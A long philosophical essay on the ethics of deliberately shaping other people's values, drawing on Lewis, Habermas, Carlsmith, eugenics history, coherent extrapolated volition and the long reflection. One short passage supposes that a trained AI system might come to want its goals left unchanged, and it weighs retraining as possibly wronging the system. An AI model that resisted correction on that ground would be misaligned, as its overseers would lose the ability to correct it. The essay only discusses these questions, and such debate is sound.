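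A more principled defense of the status quo draws on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when they could replace them with something slightly better. On this view, someone who loves her village's fierce loyalty may be right to regret losing it. But the argument depends on the loyalty being valuable, so it would apply equally if a wise headman had deliberately taught that loyalty to the villagers.

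Bostrom and Ord also apply the reversal test to control over later generations. They ask those who think it would be bad for parents to have more influence over what their children are like whether it would be good for them to have less. The philosopher Michael Sandel, who wants parents to be open to what they didn't choose, seems to think it would, so his view may pass the test, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. They also leave open whether some changes are wrong despite having good consequences.

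### Whether intention makes a difference

Deliberate influence on values may be worse than accidental influence because it gives people someone to resent. If so, the parity argument's fourth premise is false. For example, if a landslide blocks the only road to one village and a farmer deliberately blocks the only road to another, both villages may lose the same amount of trade, but only the second has anyone to resent.

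Carlsmith agrees that intention matters. He says someone who shapes another person's values on purpose seems much more like a tyrant than someone who does it by accident. He also points out that many ethical views treat a child's malaria differently if an injustice caused it, even though the child is equally ill.

But intention makes people responsible for what they do without making it wrong. The villagers would thank a farmer who deliberately diverted the landslide. People can also be responsible for doing nothing. If a head teacher sees her pupils learning in the playground to despise the children of migrants, parents could fairly ask why she let it continue, even though she didn't cause it.

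The objection shows that people who choose values should meet a higher standard than those who stand by. Most of us think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one. If the town council's lessons accidentally made children crueller, that would be worse than failing to stop them from becoming crueller by chance. So the council needs good evidence before it starts, and it owes parents an explanation that the factory's owners don't. An advantage of this responsibility is that parents can question the council and vote it out, which they can't do with natural selection.

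### Whether a chooser's mistakes are worse

Children normally get their values from many people, who make different mistakes. Suppose 100 influences each push a child toward a level of concern for strangers that is about 10 points above or below the best level. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by only about 1 point. If one ministry, just as fallible as each of those influences, sets the level instead, every child in the country will be off by the same amount, typically about 10 points.

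Eugenics is the obvious historical warning against deliberate choice. In his book's chapter on hope, Wilson looked forward to humanity changing its own genes and wrote of a "democratically contrived eugenics". Kaufman (2013) objected that democracy had been no protection, because eugenics flourished in the United States before the Nazis copied it. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's by eight votes to one in 1927, and surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people under the laws of about 30 states.

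Each American state decided on this policy for itself, and many made the same mistake because their legislators read the same experts. Errors from scattered influences therefore cancel out only if they are fairly independent. In the example with 100 influences, if the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points instead of 1.

Unguided forces can also share a bias. If selection made everyone 10 points too partial, averaging their views wouldn't remove any of that error. Hanson thinks national cultures have also become much less independent because their elites copy each other. So a careful chooser might do better than many influences that all lean the same way.

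The objection is still a good reason to have many choosers. Hoagland thought societies progress faster when more new ideas compete for acceptance, and he wanted individuals to be free to express and develop them. Skinner also wanted planned variety, since a uniform culture would have no other practices to learn from. In Overcoming Bias' *Skinner’s One Ring To Rule Culture*, Hanson credits him with seeing how much cultures need to experiment. If twenty towns teach children different lessons about strangers, and some teach none, a bad lesson harms fewer children and other towns can learn from it.

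### Whether declining to choose keeps options open

It is often sensible to wait before doing something that can't be undone. Suppose a permanent change in people's values has a 60 per cent chance of making life better by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of making it worse by 10. Making the change now gains 2 units on average. If people wait until they know which it would be, and make the change only if it is good, the average gain is 6 units minus whatever they lose through the delay. So they should wait if that loss is less than 4 units.

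This is a strong argument against permanent changes that people don't yet understand, but a much weaker one against changes they can reverse. A school, for example, can drop a lesson that turns out badly.

Waiting also keeps options open only if nothing else closes them in the meantime. Nobody decided that humanity should give up foraging, but after farming had multiplied the population, most people couldn't go back. Values can be even harder to recover, because people who have lost one may not want it again. In Alexander's story, the rats who stopped making art left descendants who didn't miss it. A society that wants its grandchildren to be able to choose whether to have art in their lives may have to teach them art now, which is itself a deliberate influence on what they value.

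### Whether refusing only leaves the choice to others

The second premise of the parity argument is too simple, because when one person declines to shape values, other people often do it instead. A father who tells his daughter nothing about money, for fear of imposing his views, leaves her to learn about it from advertisers, who have studied what children want and don't worry about imposing theirs. His restraint doesn't give her more say over her own values.

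This gives the father a good reason to say something, but anyone could use it as an excuse. A government might claim that it has to indoctrinate children because its enemies will do so otherwise, and its enemies could claim the same. Each might then use more forceful methods to keep up, leaving both in a multipolar trap. Carlsmith notes that other people are agents like oneself, with no better claim to influence the future. By the same reasoning, their claim is no worse, so the father needs some reason to think that his influence would be better for his daughter than theirs.

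He has such a reason if he cares about her and the advertisers only want her money. A government that fears its rivals' propaganda would find it harder to show that its own propaganda is any better for children.

People can sometimes restrain all competitors at once. Since 1980, Quebec has banned most commercial advertising aimed at children under 13, so no toy company there has to advertise to them just because its competitors do. The legislators made a deliberate choice that affects what children will value, but they left it to parents, teachers and the children themselves to decide what those values will be.

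## Whether choosing other people's values is domination

Even if the parity argument is sound, choosing values deliberately could still be wrong because it puts some people's minds under the control of others. A person is dominated when she is subject to someone else's will and can neither contest it nor escape. A slave owner who treats his slaves kindly still dominates them, because he can stop being kind whenever he likes. Selection dominates nobody because it has no will. Someone could therefore think selection harsher than any government and still prefer to have her values shaped by it.

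### Lewis on power over nature

The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1944) that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. In his examples, whoever owns the planes decides who may fly and can bomb people who have none, and whoever owns the radio transmitters can broadcast propaganda. He added that people who use contraception to breed selectively decide what later generations will be like without their consent.

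Carlsmith thinks Lewis lumps together powers that differ morally. Selling people plane tickets gives them another option, which is morally very different from bombing them. One person can also gain power without anyone else losing it. But he accepts that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

Lewis then points out that every generation shapes the next and rejects some of what the previous one taught it. If one generation could use selective breeding and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased, it would have power over everyone born later. Those people might own wonderful machines, but their ancestors would have decided what they would use them for. Only a few members of that generation would do the choosing, so Lewis expected a few hundred people to rule billions.

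This would be very different from the influence that parents and teachers have always had, because ordinary influence fades. Suppose each generation's teaching determines half of the next generation's values and affects later generations only through the ones in between. After ten generations, about 0.1 per cent of the original influence would be left. If teaching determined 99 per cent of the next generation's values, about 90 per cent would be left.

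Lewis was glad that earlier educators had little power. Plato wanted the state to bring up infants, and John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry. Lewis thought that obstinate mothers, nurses and children had saved humanity from these plans.

### Initiating and conditioning

Lewis accepted that children need to have their values shaped, because he thought moral theory alone won't make anyone behave well. He said he would rather play cards against a moral sceptic who was raised to believe that gentlemen don't cheat than against a blameless moral philosopher who grew up among card cheats.

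He objected to a particular way of doing it. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country, and believes it, is passing on a value he holds himself. Lewis calls this *initiating* the boy. A modern educator who thinks such values are only feelings might teach the same lesson because brave young men are useful to everyone who stays at home. Lewis calls this *conditioning*. He compares the father to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the educator to a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

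Lewis's contrast between the Roman father and the educator depends on several differences. The father believes what he teaches, thinks the duty applies to him too, and expects the lesson to make his son a better man. The educator hides his reasons and acts for other people's benefit. But these features don't always go together. An inquisitor may believe and live by the creed he forces on a prisoner, yet this is hardly the kind of teaching Lewis defends. A mother who thinks morality rests on human feelings may teach her daughter kindness openly, for the daughter's sake, while trying to be kind herself. By Lewis's reasoning she is conditioning her daughter, though she does almost everything the Roman father does.

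Lewis also worried that teachers can influence pupils without noticing. His example is a school textbook which taught that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis doubted that its writers meant any harm. But a boy doing his English homework has no idea that he is also learning a philosophy, and ten years later he may take one side in a controversy without ever having recognised it as one.

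### Whether the conditioners must be tyrants

Lewis thought that earlier teachers answered to the same moral standard as their pupils. He called this standard the *Tao* (Chinese for "way") and believed that most cultures had recognised it. His "conditioners" are people who have learned to produce any conscience they like and therefore regard every moral standard as something to manufacture. They can't use duty to decide which conscience to produce, because duty is part of what they are deciding.

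Lewis says the conditioners have only "I want" left to guide them. Some of their impulses may be kind, but they would have no reason to prefer those, and which they followed would depend on heredity, digestion and the weather. People who had set out to conquer nature would then be under its control, because natural impulses would rule the conditioners, who would rule everyone else. He concludes that even the idea of "a rule which is not tyranny" requires a belief in objective value.

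Carlsmith points out that this gives people a reason to hope that objective values exist, but no evidence that they do. If they don't exist, rulers who pretend they do don't free anybody, and may only find it harder to notice that they are tyrants.

He also thinks Lewis is wrong about what people would want without the Tao. A woman who learns that her love for her children evolved doesn't start treating them like poultry, and she may want them to think for themselves. Lewis expected benevolent impulses to have little influence on people who no longer judged benevolence to be good. He also doubted that any man in history had stepped outside traditional morality, gained power and used it kindly. But many rulers who believed firmly in objective morality were cruel too, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour believing in it.

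Even with a shared standard, the teacher's own will would still shape the lesson. Lewis's list of traditional maxims from Egypt, Babylon, China, Rome and elsewhere includes both special duties to relatives and love for strangers. A teacher who accepts the whole list still has to decide how much weight to give each maxim, so two such teachers could bring up very different children.

Lewis identifies a real difficulty for anti-realists, as Carlsmith admits. If there are moral truths, a teacher and her pupil can look for them together, and the teacher may turn out to be wrong. If there are none, she can still help him work out what follows from his own values. But if she changes his most basic values, it is harder to say how this differs from rearranging his mind to suit herself.

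Lewis was also right that people are safer when their rulers have to obey the same rules as everyone else. But this doesn't require agreement about objective value. A court can enforce a constitution against a president even if its judges disagree about moral realism.

### Habermas on designed children

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave a different argument, which applies even if the people choosing are loving parents with firm moral beliefs. He was thinking of a "liberal eugenics" in which parents buy genetic traits for their children on a market, without any government plan.

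He held that in a modern society people should decide for themselves what sort of life is good. A culture can last in such a society only by convincing its younger generations, "who can also say no". He feared that a genetically designed child might lose some of this ability to refuse.

Pugh (2014), in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, finds two arguments for this in Habermas, one of which is about parents' expectations. Suppose parents choose genes that are likely to make their daughter musical, and she wants to be a carpenter. All parents have hopes for their children, but these parents have acted on theirs by shaping her body. She can argue with her parents but can't undo their genetic choice, and she may feel that she has no right to refuse the life they chose. Pugh notes that the argument doesn't assume that genes fix what a person becomes.

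This argument works less well for values than for talents. The reluctant musician at least knows she disagrees with her parents. If they had instead successfully chosen genes to make her devoted to her family, she would probably be glad to be devoted. She would have nothing to rebel against, even though her parents would have influenced her more deeply.

Habermas's other argument covers this case. He borrows the idea of *natality* from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who used it for the fact that each birth brings a new person into the world. Upbringing shapes everyone, so someone who wants to see herself as the author of her own life needs to believe that she is more than the product of her upbringing. Habermas thinks she can believe this if something in her existed before other people began to influence her. If her parents chose her genes according to their values, nothing in her came before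 their plans.

The designed person could also never outgrow her unequal relationship with the designer. Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?* quotes Habermas's complaint that a designer alters how another person's identity forms "in an asymmetrical and irrevocable way". He thought this threatened people's ability to regard each other as equals.

Elizabeth Fenton objects that Habermas treats human nature as fixed and assumes it should stay as it is. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* defends him on both points. He clearly believes genetic engineering could change human nature, which is why it worries him, and he doesn't want to preserve human nature merely because we have it now.

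### Whether upbringing does the same

Parents have always shaped their children without asking permission. *Existentialism and My ‘Postwolf’ Dachshund* gives the examples of medical treatment, schooling and religion, which parents choose even when the child objects, and asks why genetic choices should have to meet a stricter standard.

Habermas answers that upbringing is a form of communication. A girl whose parents take her to church can ask why, argue, and eventually stop going, and her parents may change their minds. If her parents choose her genes, they do so before she can object, and the choice can't be reversed.

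This difference is real, but it doesn't neatly separate genes from upbringing. A baby can't respond to reasons either, and nobody can redo their first two years. Lewis's schoolboy could talk, but he couldn't object to a philosophy he didn't know he was learning. According to NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026), critics have accused Habermas of idealising communication and ignoring power imbalances, and conversations between parents and small children are among the most unequal.

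Habermas could reply that genetic design would give parents much more power than upbringing does. The twin studies support him, since genes seem to explain more of the differences in people's values than the family home does. Parents who may largely fail to teach their daughter loyalty might succeed if they could choose the relevant genes. But scientists would first have to find those genes, and even a highly heritable value depends partly on things other than genes.

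Habermas's exception for medicine is a bigger problem for his argument. He allows parents to remove a gene for a terrible disease because we can presume that the child would consent. But Pugh points out that the cured child's genes also reflect somebody else's decision. If she needs an unplanned origin to see herself as the author of her life, a cure deprives her of it just as an enhancement would. What counts as healthy also depends partly on values, since some deaf parents don't consider deafness an illness.

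Presumed consent may also permit more than Habermas wants. A child might well have agreed to a better memory, which would help her in almost any life she chose. Pugh answers that having more options isn't the same as being free to do what one wants, as the reluctant musician shows. But a good memory doesn't commit anyone to a particular career, whereas devotion to one's family favours some lives over others. Habermas's objection is therefore stronger against choosing a child's values than against choosing many of her abilities.

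### Bob instead of Alice

Carlsmith's main reply to Lewis begins with a thought experiment. A boulder is rolling toward a button that would create Alice, who wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. You can divert the boulder to another button, which would create Bob, who loves joy, beauty and being alive. If you do, you choose Bob's values. But you haven't broken into Alice's house and changed her brain while she slept, because Alice never existed, and Bob is glad that you created him.

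Carlsmith thinks Lewis confuses these two kinds of influence. Altering Alice overrides what she already wants, but Bob had no earlier wishes to override. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that most large decisions about the future are like the choice between Alice and Bob. A policy that changes when couples meet or conceive changes which sperm meets which egg, so after a few generations almost everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed.

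This helps less with schools, Lewis's own example, because a government that introduces a new textbook next September is influencing children who already exist. Anyone who wants to avoid altering Alice has to ask whether the pupil has settled values yet, and whether the book gives her a chance to disagree.

Carlsmith also denies that being chosen makes Bob less free. Suppose you create Bob because you know he will choose joy, then give him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. He can take as long as he likes, and nobody will punish him if he chooses paperclips. He chooses joy because he loves it. Carlsmith's view is a form of *compatibilism*, which holds that people can act freely even if earlier causes explain everything they do. If you discovered today that some powerful being had created you because it wanted someone with your goals, you could still quit your job and join a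 circus, just as you could yesterday.

He concludes that one generation's freedom doesn't have to come at the expense of the next's. If Bob is unfree because his values have causes, then so is everyone else, including people whose values came from natural selection, and the designer isn't to blame for that.

This seems right about freedom of choice, but it only partly answers Habermas. Bob may be fully free and still feel that he can never be his creator's equal. Whether she dominates him depends on what happens after she creates him. If she leaves him alone, she has no more power over him than a dead grandparent would, but if she can rewrite his values whenever he disappoints her, he is in the same position as the kindly treated slave.

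### Keeping norms of consent

Anti-realists can also object to altering Alice. Carlsmith suggests that it matters whether people agree to an influence, understand it, and are free to walk away. The method matters too. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

Carlsmith allows an exception for defence. Suppose a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you can stop him only with a dart containing a drug that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks you may use it, since you would be justified in shooting him. The attack on the children justifies the dart, so you may not use it on a neighbour merely because her values differ from yours, if all she wants is to stack boxes of paperclips peacefully in her own yard.

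The same distinction matters for artificial minds. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting its internal settings, and Carlsmith thinks that at some stage it might develop goals and not want anyone to change them. If such a system matters morally, further training could be more like altering Alice than creating Bob. Developers might be able to justify this as self-defence if the system wanted to kill people, but it would be much harder to justify turning a harmless system into an ideal servant.

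### Children and loyal subjects

Consent is little help with young children. Carlsmith imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach her child to share, since he might at heart be a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, who would despise the lesson if he thought it through. But there is probably no fact about what a toddler is like at heart.

The parent could ask instead whether her child will be able to examine the lesson when he grows up and reject it if he wants to. For that, he needs to know that other people live differently and to have the skills to join them. This is a better test than whether he will approve of the lesson, because the lesson will affect his answer. A boy whose parents teach him never to question his elders may grow up to be grateful for it.

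The United States Supreme Court faced this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The parents feared high school would draw their children away from the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the Court had considered the parents' wishes without finding out what most of the children wanted. Teenagers, unlike toddlers, can answer that question, but they may not be able to answer it well if they have never seen another way of life.

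Carlsmith's hardest case is a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. He hasn't altered anybody, his subjects are as free as Bob, and all are glad to exist. Carlsmith still thinks this could be tyranny over the future.

The subjects' approval does nothing to justify the regime, because the dictator created only people who would approve of it. They would approve even if it were terrible. If he also keeps the power to punish or replace them, he dominates them, even if they don't mind. He also wrongs the people alive when he makes the decision, because they had as much claim as he did to influence what came next, and he took their share of that influence.

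A mother who hopes her children will share her politics isn't doing the same thing on a small scale, because her children will meet teachers, friends and neighbours she didn't choose, and other parents will raise children who disagree with hers.

### Coercive eugenics

A ruler who wanted to choose the next generation would need to control who has children, as many governments did in the twentieth century. Eugenics was an attempt to improve a population's heredity, and its supporters hoped to improve character as well as health and intelligence. Indiana's 1907 sterilization law, for example, covered "confirmed criminals" and rapists along with people whom doctors classed as idiots and imbeciles.

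Virginia's best-known victim was Carrie Buck. She became pregnant at 17 after, by her own account, her foster parents' nephew raped her. Officials sent her to a state institution where her mother already lived. A social worker thought that Buck's baby didn't seem quite normal. The state argued from this that Buck, her mother and her daughter were all feeble-minded by heredity, though the daughter later made the honour roll at school. When the Supreme Court ruled against Buck in 1927, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state that can compel vaccination can also compel sterilisation. He added that a nation that asks its best citizens to die for it can ask a smaller sacrifice of people who weaken it. Surgeons sterilised Buck that October.

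In 1942 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the sterilisation of repeat offenders, partly because it covered thieves but exempted embezzlers. The Court has never overruled Buck v. Bell, and Virginia kept its sterilisation law until 1974.

Germany's sterilisation law of July 1933 set up special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, and surgeons sterilised about 400,000 people under the law. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s. Many of them signed a consent form, some because officials wouldn't otherwise let them leave an institution or have an abortion. Historians disagree about how many really consented.

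This history strongly supports what Lewis said about power. Officials and surgeons decided whether people like Buck could have children, though eugenicists described their project as humanity taking charge of its own evolution. Lewis named eugenics as one of the conditioners' tools and thought democracies were moving toward conditioning too, which fits the American and Swedish cases.

It gives less support to his claim that the danger comes from people who recognise no standard above themselves. Holmes was a moral sceptic, but clergymen also supported eugenics, and some entered the American Eugenics Society's 1926 competition for the best sermon on the subject. But Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilisation in 1930, and the only judge who voted for Buck was the Court's only Catholic. Belief in objective morality seems to have led some people to resist eugenics and others to support it.

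The history bears only indirectly on Habermas's argument, because he was concerned about parents designing their children, while governments sterilised people nobody had designed. Carlsmith's distinction fits better. Buck could complain about what surgeons did to her, even though the children she never had can't complain that Virginia prevented them from existing. Choosing Bob instead of Alice looks harmless when the choice involves only a boulder and two buttons, but a government can choose the next generation only through people who are already alive, and it wrongs them if it acts without their consent.

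## By what standard and procedure values could be chosen

Suppose a town wants its children to grow up less hostile to outsiders. It asks everyone's opinion and forces nobody, unlike Virginia, which sterilized Carrie Buck against her will. The townspeople still have to rely on values they already have to decide that less hostility would be better.

### Using values to judge values

Lewis thought this circle would trap anyone who tried to choose values from outside traditional morality. "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge," he wrote of his conditioners. They can't appeal to the good of posterity either, because they have to decide whether people should go on caring about posterity.

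Carlsmith answers that people can examine their values without stepping outside them. A woman who could rewrite her own mind might ask whether to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty. She can say no because the change would lead her to help make the world crueller, which she doesn't want. Lewis would call this test unfair. Carlsmith replies that she is using what she loves now to choose between two things she might love later, and that the power to change what she loves doesn't take away her present love. Similarly, if you could decide to call cats "dogs" from tomorrow, you could still talk sensibly about dogs today.

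So the woman isn't confused. But a man who already loves cruelty could reason the same way and go on loving it. A useful method should at least help people find out when their own values conflict with something they do.

The best-known method is *reflective equilibrium*, which Nelson Goodman described for logic in the 1950s and Rawls applied to ethics. You start with judgements you feel sure of and look for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you trust less, then check the rest again. For example, a woman may think that her town should turn refugees away, and also that nobody should suffer for where they were born. She can't fully keep both. If she remembers that her grandparents were refugees, she may decide to give up the judgement about her town. She could have questioned the principle instead, but she couldn't question everything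 at once. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people in this position to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, who have to stand on some planks while they replace others.

Lewis accepted a version of this. He contrasted a poet, who changes a language in ways that suit its spirit, with a theorist who wants to rewrite its spelling for commercial convenience. In his view, a legitimate moral reformer shows a precept's defenders that it conflicts with another they consider more fundamental. Unlike Rawls, he thought the most basic precepts were not open to question.

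The philosopher Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, argues that people can do better than Lewis's conditioners, who have only their strongest impulse to follow. His example is a man who could remove his desire for chocolate. The man can ask why he likes it, how the taste evolved, what part it has played in his life and what his friends think. He can then base his decision on much more than the craving he feels at the time. But Jordan concedes that everything still depends on the state of mind the man starts from.

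This circularity limits what the method can do. As Street argued, values that fit together may share the same contaminated source, and two people who start in different places may each reach a stable set of values and still disagree. Someone can still sensibly choose values for herself, but her careful reflection alone gives her neighbours no reason to accept them.

### Reflection, survival or agreement

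The town could try to go by what people would want if they had thought about it properly, rather than what they want now. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed an ambitious version of this standard called *coherent extrapolated volition*. He imagined a very powerful AI system that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act only where those wishes agreed. If a man hates migrants only because he wrongly thinks they spread disease, the system would discount his hatred. If well-informed people still disagreed about how much a country owes to foreigners, it would leave that question alone.

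What people would want after reflection depends on how they reflect. Carlsmith imagines someone making a baby superintelligent without first letting it grow up. A baby wants milk, its mother and a toy, and an all-powerful being with values extrapolated from those wants could be monstrous. Adults have more settled values, but the order in which they learn and experience things can still change what they come to want. Someone who reads about the massacres his people suffered before he meets the killers' descendants may end up more bitter than if he had befriended them first. Whoever designs the reflection process has to choose the order, and will use their own values to do it.

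Whether a value helps a group survive depends on which group one counts. *Multilevel cultural evolution* (David Sloan Wilson, Madhavan and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same behaviour can help at one scale and harm at another. Looking after relatives is good for a family, but in a government office it becomes nepotism. Concern for one's own nation can lead to war with others. If two villages compete for one river, hostility may help each village survive while making it more likely that they ruin the valley they share. Anyone who chooses values by whether they help the group survive first has to decide whether the group is one village or the whole valley.

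A third possibility is to look for values that people with different outlooks can all accept. Rawls hoped that citizens of different religions could support the same basic political rules, each for their own reasons. For example, a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist can all agree that nobody should beat up foreigners in the street without agreeing about God.

But agreement is worth little if it leaves out people it affects. In 1787 the delegates who wrote the American constitution disagreed about slavery and, without consulting the slaves, found terms that most delegates could accept. They barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and they counted three-fifths of the slaves when deciding how many seats each state would get. Giving everyone affected a veto would have let the slaves block slavery, but it would also have let slave owners block its abolition. The philosopher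 T. M. Scanlon avoids this by asking which principles nobody could *reasonably* reject. That seems right, but people also have to use their values to decide whose objections are reasonable.

None of these standards is enough on its own. What people would endorse after reflection is probably the best guide to what is worth wanting, but it is a poor justification for force, because each side in a dispute can claim that the other would agree if it thought harder. Acceptability to people who disagree is the better standard for anything the town means to impose on everyone. Survival matters mostly as a limit that rules out values that would destroy the people who hold them.

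### Conditions on the procedure

People who can't agree on a standard may still agree on a fair procedure. Carlsmith's conditions for influencing someone who already exists were that she agrees to the influence, understands it, can walk away, and is influenced through argument rather than by direct alteration of her mind. A society choosing values needs a few more conditions.

The people whose values are easiest to shape are toddlers and those not yet born, and they can't consent. The nearest substitute for consent is *reversibility*, which means avoiding doing things that they couldn't later undo.

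*Influence through reasons* is hard to define because teachers use stories, songs and example as well as argument. A workable test is whether the influence would fail if the person saw that the reasons were bad. A lesson about how refugees live can lose its influence if a pupil learns that the teacher made the stories up. But a drug in the water that made people trust foreigners would work just as well on someone who knew of excellent reasons to distrust them.

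The people who will live with a decision should share in making it. Carlsmith thinks the process of choosing humanity's long-term direction needs fairness, inclusiveness and political legitimacy as well as wisdom. A council of philosophers might reach better conclusions than a town's voters, but the voters would have good reason to resent the council deciding for them, and they know things about their own lives that the council doesn't.

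*Plurality* means that different families, towns and countries keep different values. An earlier argument for it was that scattered mistakes do less damage than a single shared one. Plurality also makes decisions easier to reverse. Jordan notes that technology might let people restore their old motives, but that whether they wanted to would depend on what they had changed. Suppose everyone in a country takes a pill that makes them obedient, and the antidote is free at every pharmacy. The change is reversible in principle, but nobody will ask for the antidote unless someone tells them to. People in a neighbouring country that never took the pill can at least point out what has happened.

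### Lock-in and the long reflection

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the most sustained case for keeping choices of values reversible in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He worries about *lock-in*, in which one set of values becomes so firmly established that later people can't change it. In his example of ancient China, many schools of thought competed until the Han emperors made Confucianism the official doctrine in the second century BC. It kept that position, with interruptions, for about two thousand years. Future rulers might use AI to stay in power even longer, because AI systems don't die and can be copied exactly.

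MacAskill argues mainly from history. People in almost any earlier century were as confident in their values as we are, but if they had fixed them permanently, they would have preserved slavery or the subjection of women. It would be a remarkable coincidence if we were the first generation with no serious moral mistakes left to find, so we shouldn't fix our values either.

He and the philosopher Toby Ord have therefore suggested a *long reflection*. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critique of the plan, humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then avoid irreversible decisions for a long time. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description in which people would use this time to work out what is ultimately of value before deciding, for instance, whether to spread to the stars. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long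 reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, lists proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years.

Hanson objects that irreversible change mostly doesn't come from big decisions that someone could postpone. American cities came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that they should. Millions of people bought cars and houses, shops moved to where the drivers were, and after fifty years the change would have been very expensive to undo. According to the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion that Hanson joined, preventing changes like this for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If any small group could veto ending the discussion, it might last forever.

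A serious problem with the veto is that it can prolong the reflection long after almost everyone wants to stop. Suppose that 100 groups must all agree to end it, and that each has an independent 95 per cent chance of voting yes. The chance of a unanimous yes in any one vote is about 0.6 per cent. If the groups vote every ten years, the reflection is more likely than not to still be going on after a thousand years. A simple majority rule would avoid this delay, but it would also allow a majority to end the reflection in the first decade, before anyone had reflected much.

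One participant replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out irreversible ones. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much effort and coordination one allows, and that with enough of both, only extinction is clearly irreversible. That is a fair point against a general ban on irreversible change, but a weaker one against a short list of prohibitions, such as a rule against giving any ruler or machine power that nobody could take back. Hanson thinks it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

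Even a short list of bans would be hard to keep to if something on it were attractive enough. Another participant imagined scientists learning to stop ageing. Few people would agree to die at 120 while philosophers spent a thousand years considering whether a society of ageless people was a good idea. The timing is also a problem, because the reflection is supposed to begin after humanity has survived its most dangerous technologies, and people may have to make many of the most important decisions before then.

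More thinking may not be what people need. The proposal for a *Long (Self-)Correction* starts from the complaint that the term "long reflection" makes lack of time sound like humanity's main problem. A bigot with a thousand free years might become well read without becoming less bigoted.

MacAskill has since promoted a broader idea, *viatopia*, in an essay for Forethought, a research organisation where he works. Viatopia is a state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He fears that without such an aim, society's future will be left to markets and rivalry between states. Viatopia is less demanding than a long reflection, because a society can keep its options open while it continues to change. But MacAskill also recognises a paradox in trying to prevent lock-in. To keep people free to change their values, a society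 may have to make some institutions, such as free speech, hard to abolish.

### Six ways to reduce hostility to outsiders

The town in the example could use several methods to reduce hostility to outsiders. The table shows how well each would meet the conditions.

| Method | Consent | Works through reasons | Shared decision | Plurality | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Adults can refuse; young children can't | Yes, if pupils may argue back | Parents, teachers and voters | High, if schools differ | Good |
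| Institutional reform | By voting, not person by person | Partly | Yes, in a democracy | Different countries can differ | Good but slow |
| Managed cultural evolution | Yes, in groups that people can leave | Partly | Yes, if members choose the goal | High in methods, lower in goals | Good |
| Biomedical moral enhancement | Only if voluntary | No | Only if voters decide | Low if compulsory | Depends on the treatment |
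| Embryo selection | None from the child | No | Usually only the parents | High, unless parents follow a fashion | None for the child's genes |
| AI developers' value documents | Unclear | Partly | Mostly the company | Low, with few companies | Good while people can retrain the system |

Teaching is the best method in theory, but it may not work through argument, as philosophers might hope. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reported in 2020 on experiments in which canvassers talked to American voters at their doors, in some cases about illegal immigrants. When the canvassers listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters, the voters became slightly less hostile, and the effect lasted for months. When the canvassers only gave arguments, attitudes barely changed. This needn't count against the method, because a true story about one immigrant is evidence about what immigrants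 are like, and a voter can find it unconvincing.

People can also change the conditions that make hostility attractive. In *Our Moral Fate* (2020), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that evolution gave humans a flexible moral psychology that responds to its surroundings, rather than a simply tribal one. People tend to exclude outsiders who are likely to bring violence or disease, or to compete for scarce food. When life is safe and institutions reward cooperation with strangers, people are freer to think critically about their rules and include others. Buchanan thinks this flexibility explains how so many people came to accept that all human beings have basic rights, which evolved favouritism alone doesn't explain. Since humans now build most of their own surroundings, he wants them to design institutions with these effects in mind.

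In a study published in 2020, Salma Mousa organised amateur football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes, and added Muslim players to some of the Christian teams at random. Six months later, Christians who had played with Muslims were more likely to train with Muslims, but they were hardly more comfortable with Muslims they didn't know. So a better institution can change how people treat the outsiders they meet there, though the change may not spread far on its own.

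Buchanan's method has a drawback that follows from his own theory. If people become tribal when they feel threatened, a politician can make them tribal by describing migrants as a plague. Reformers and demagogues would then be using the same mechanism. But the reformer can tell the public what she is doing and why. A mixed football league still works after the players learn that it was set up to help them get to know each other, while a warning about an invented plague stops working once people know it was invented.

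In managed cultural evolution, people pick a goal, try out different ways of reaching it, and copy those that work. Wilson and colleagues give the example of Toyota's factories, where workers report any fault, test possible solutions and check how each affects the whole plant. They also rely on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who found that villagers can manage shared forests and fisheries without a government or private owners if they follow certain principles, such as making decisions together. For a group's relations with outsiders, Wilson and colleagues propose the welfare of the whole earth as the goal. They think a person can say she is first of all a human being as easily as she can say she is an American.

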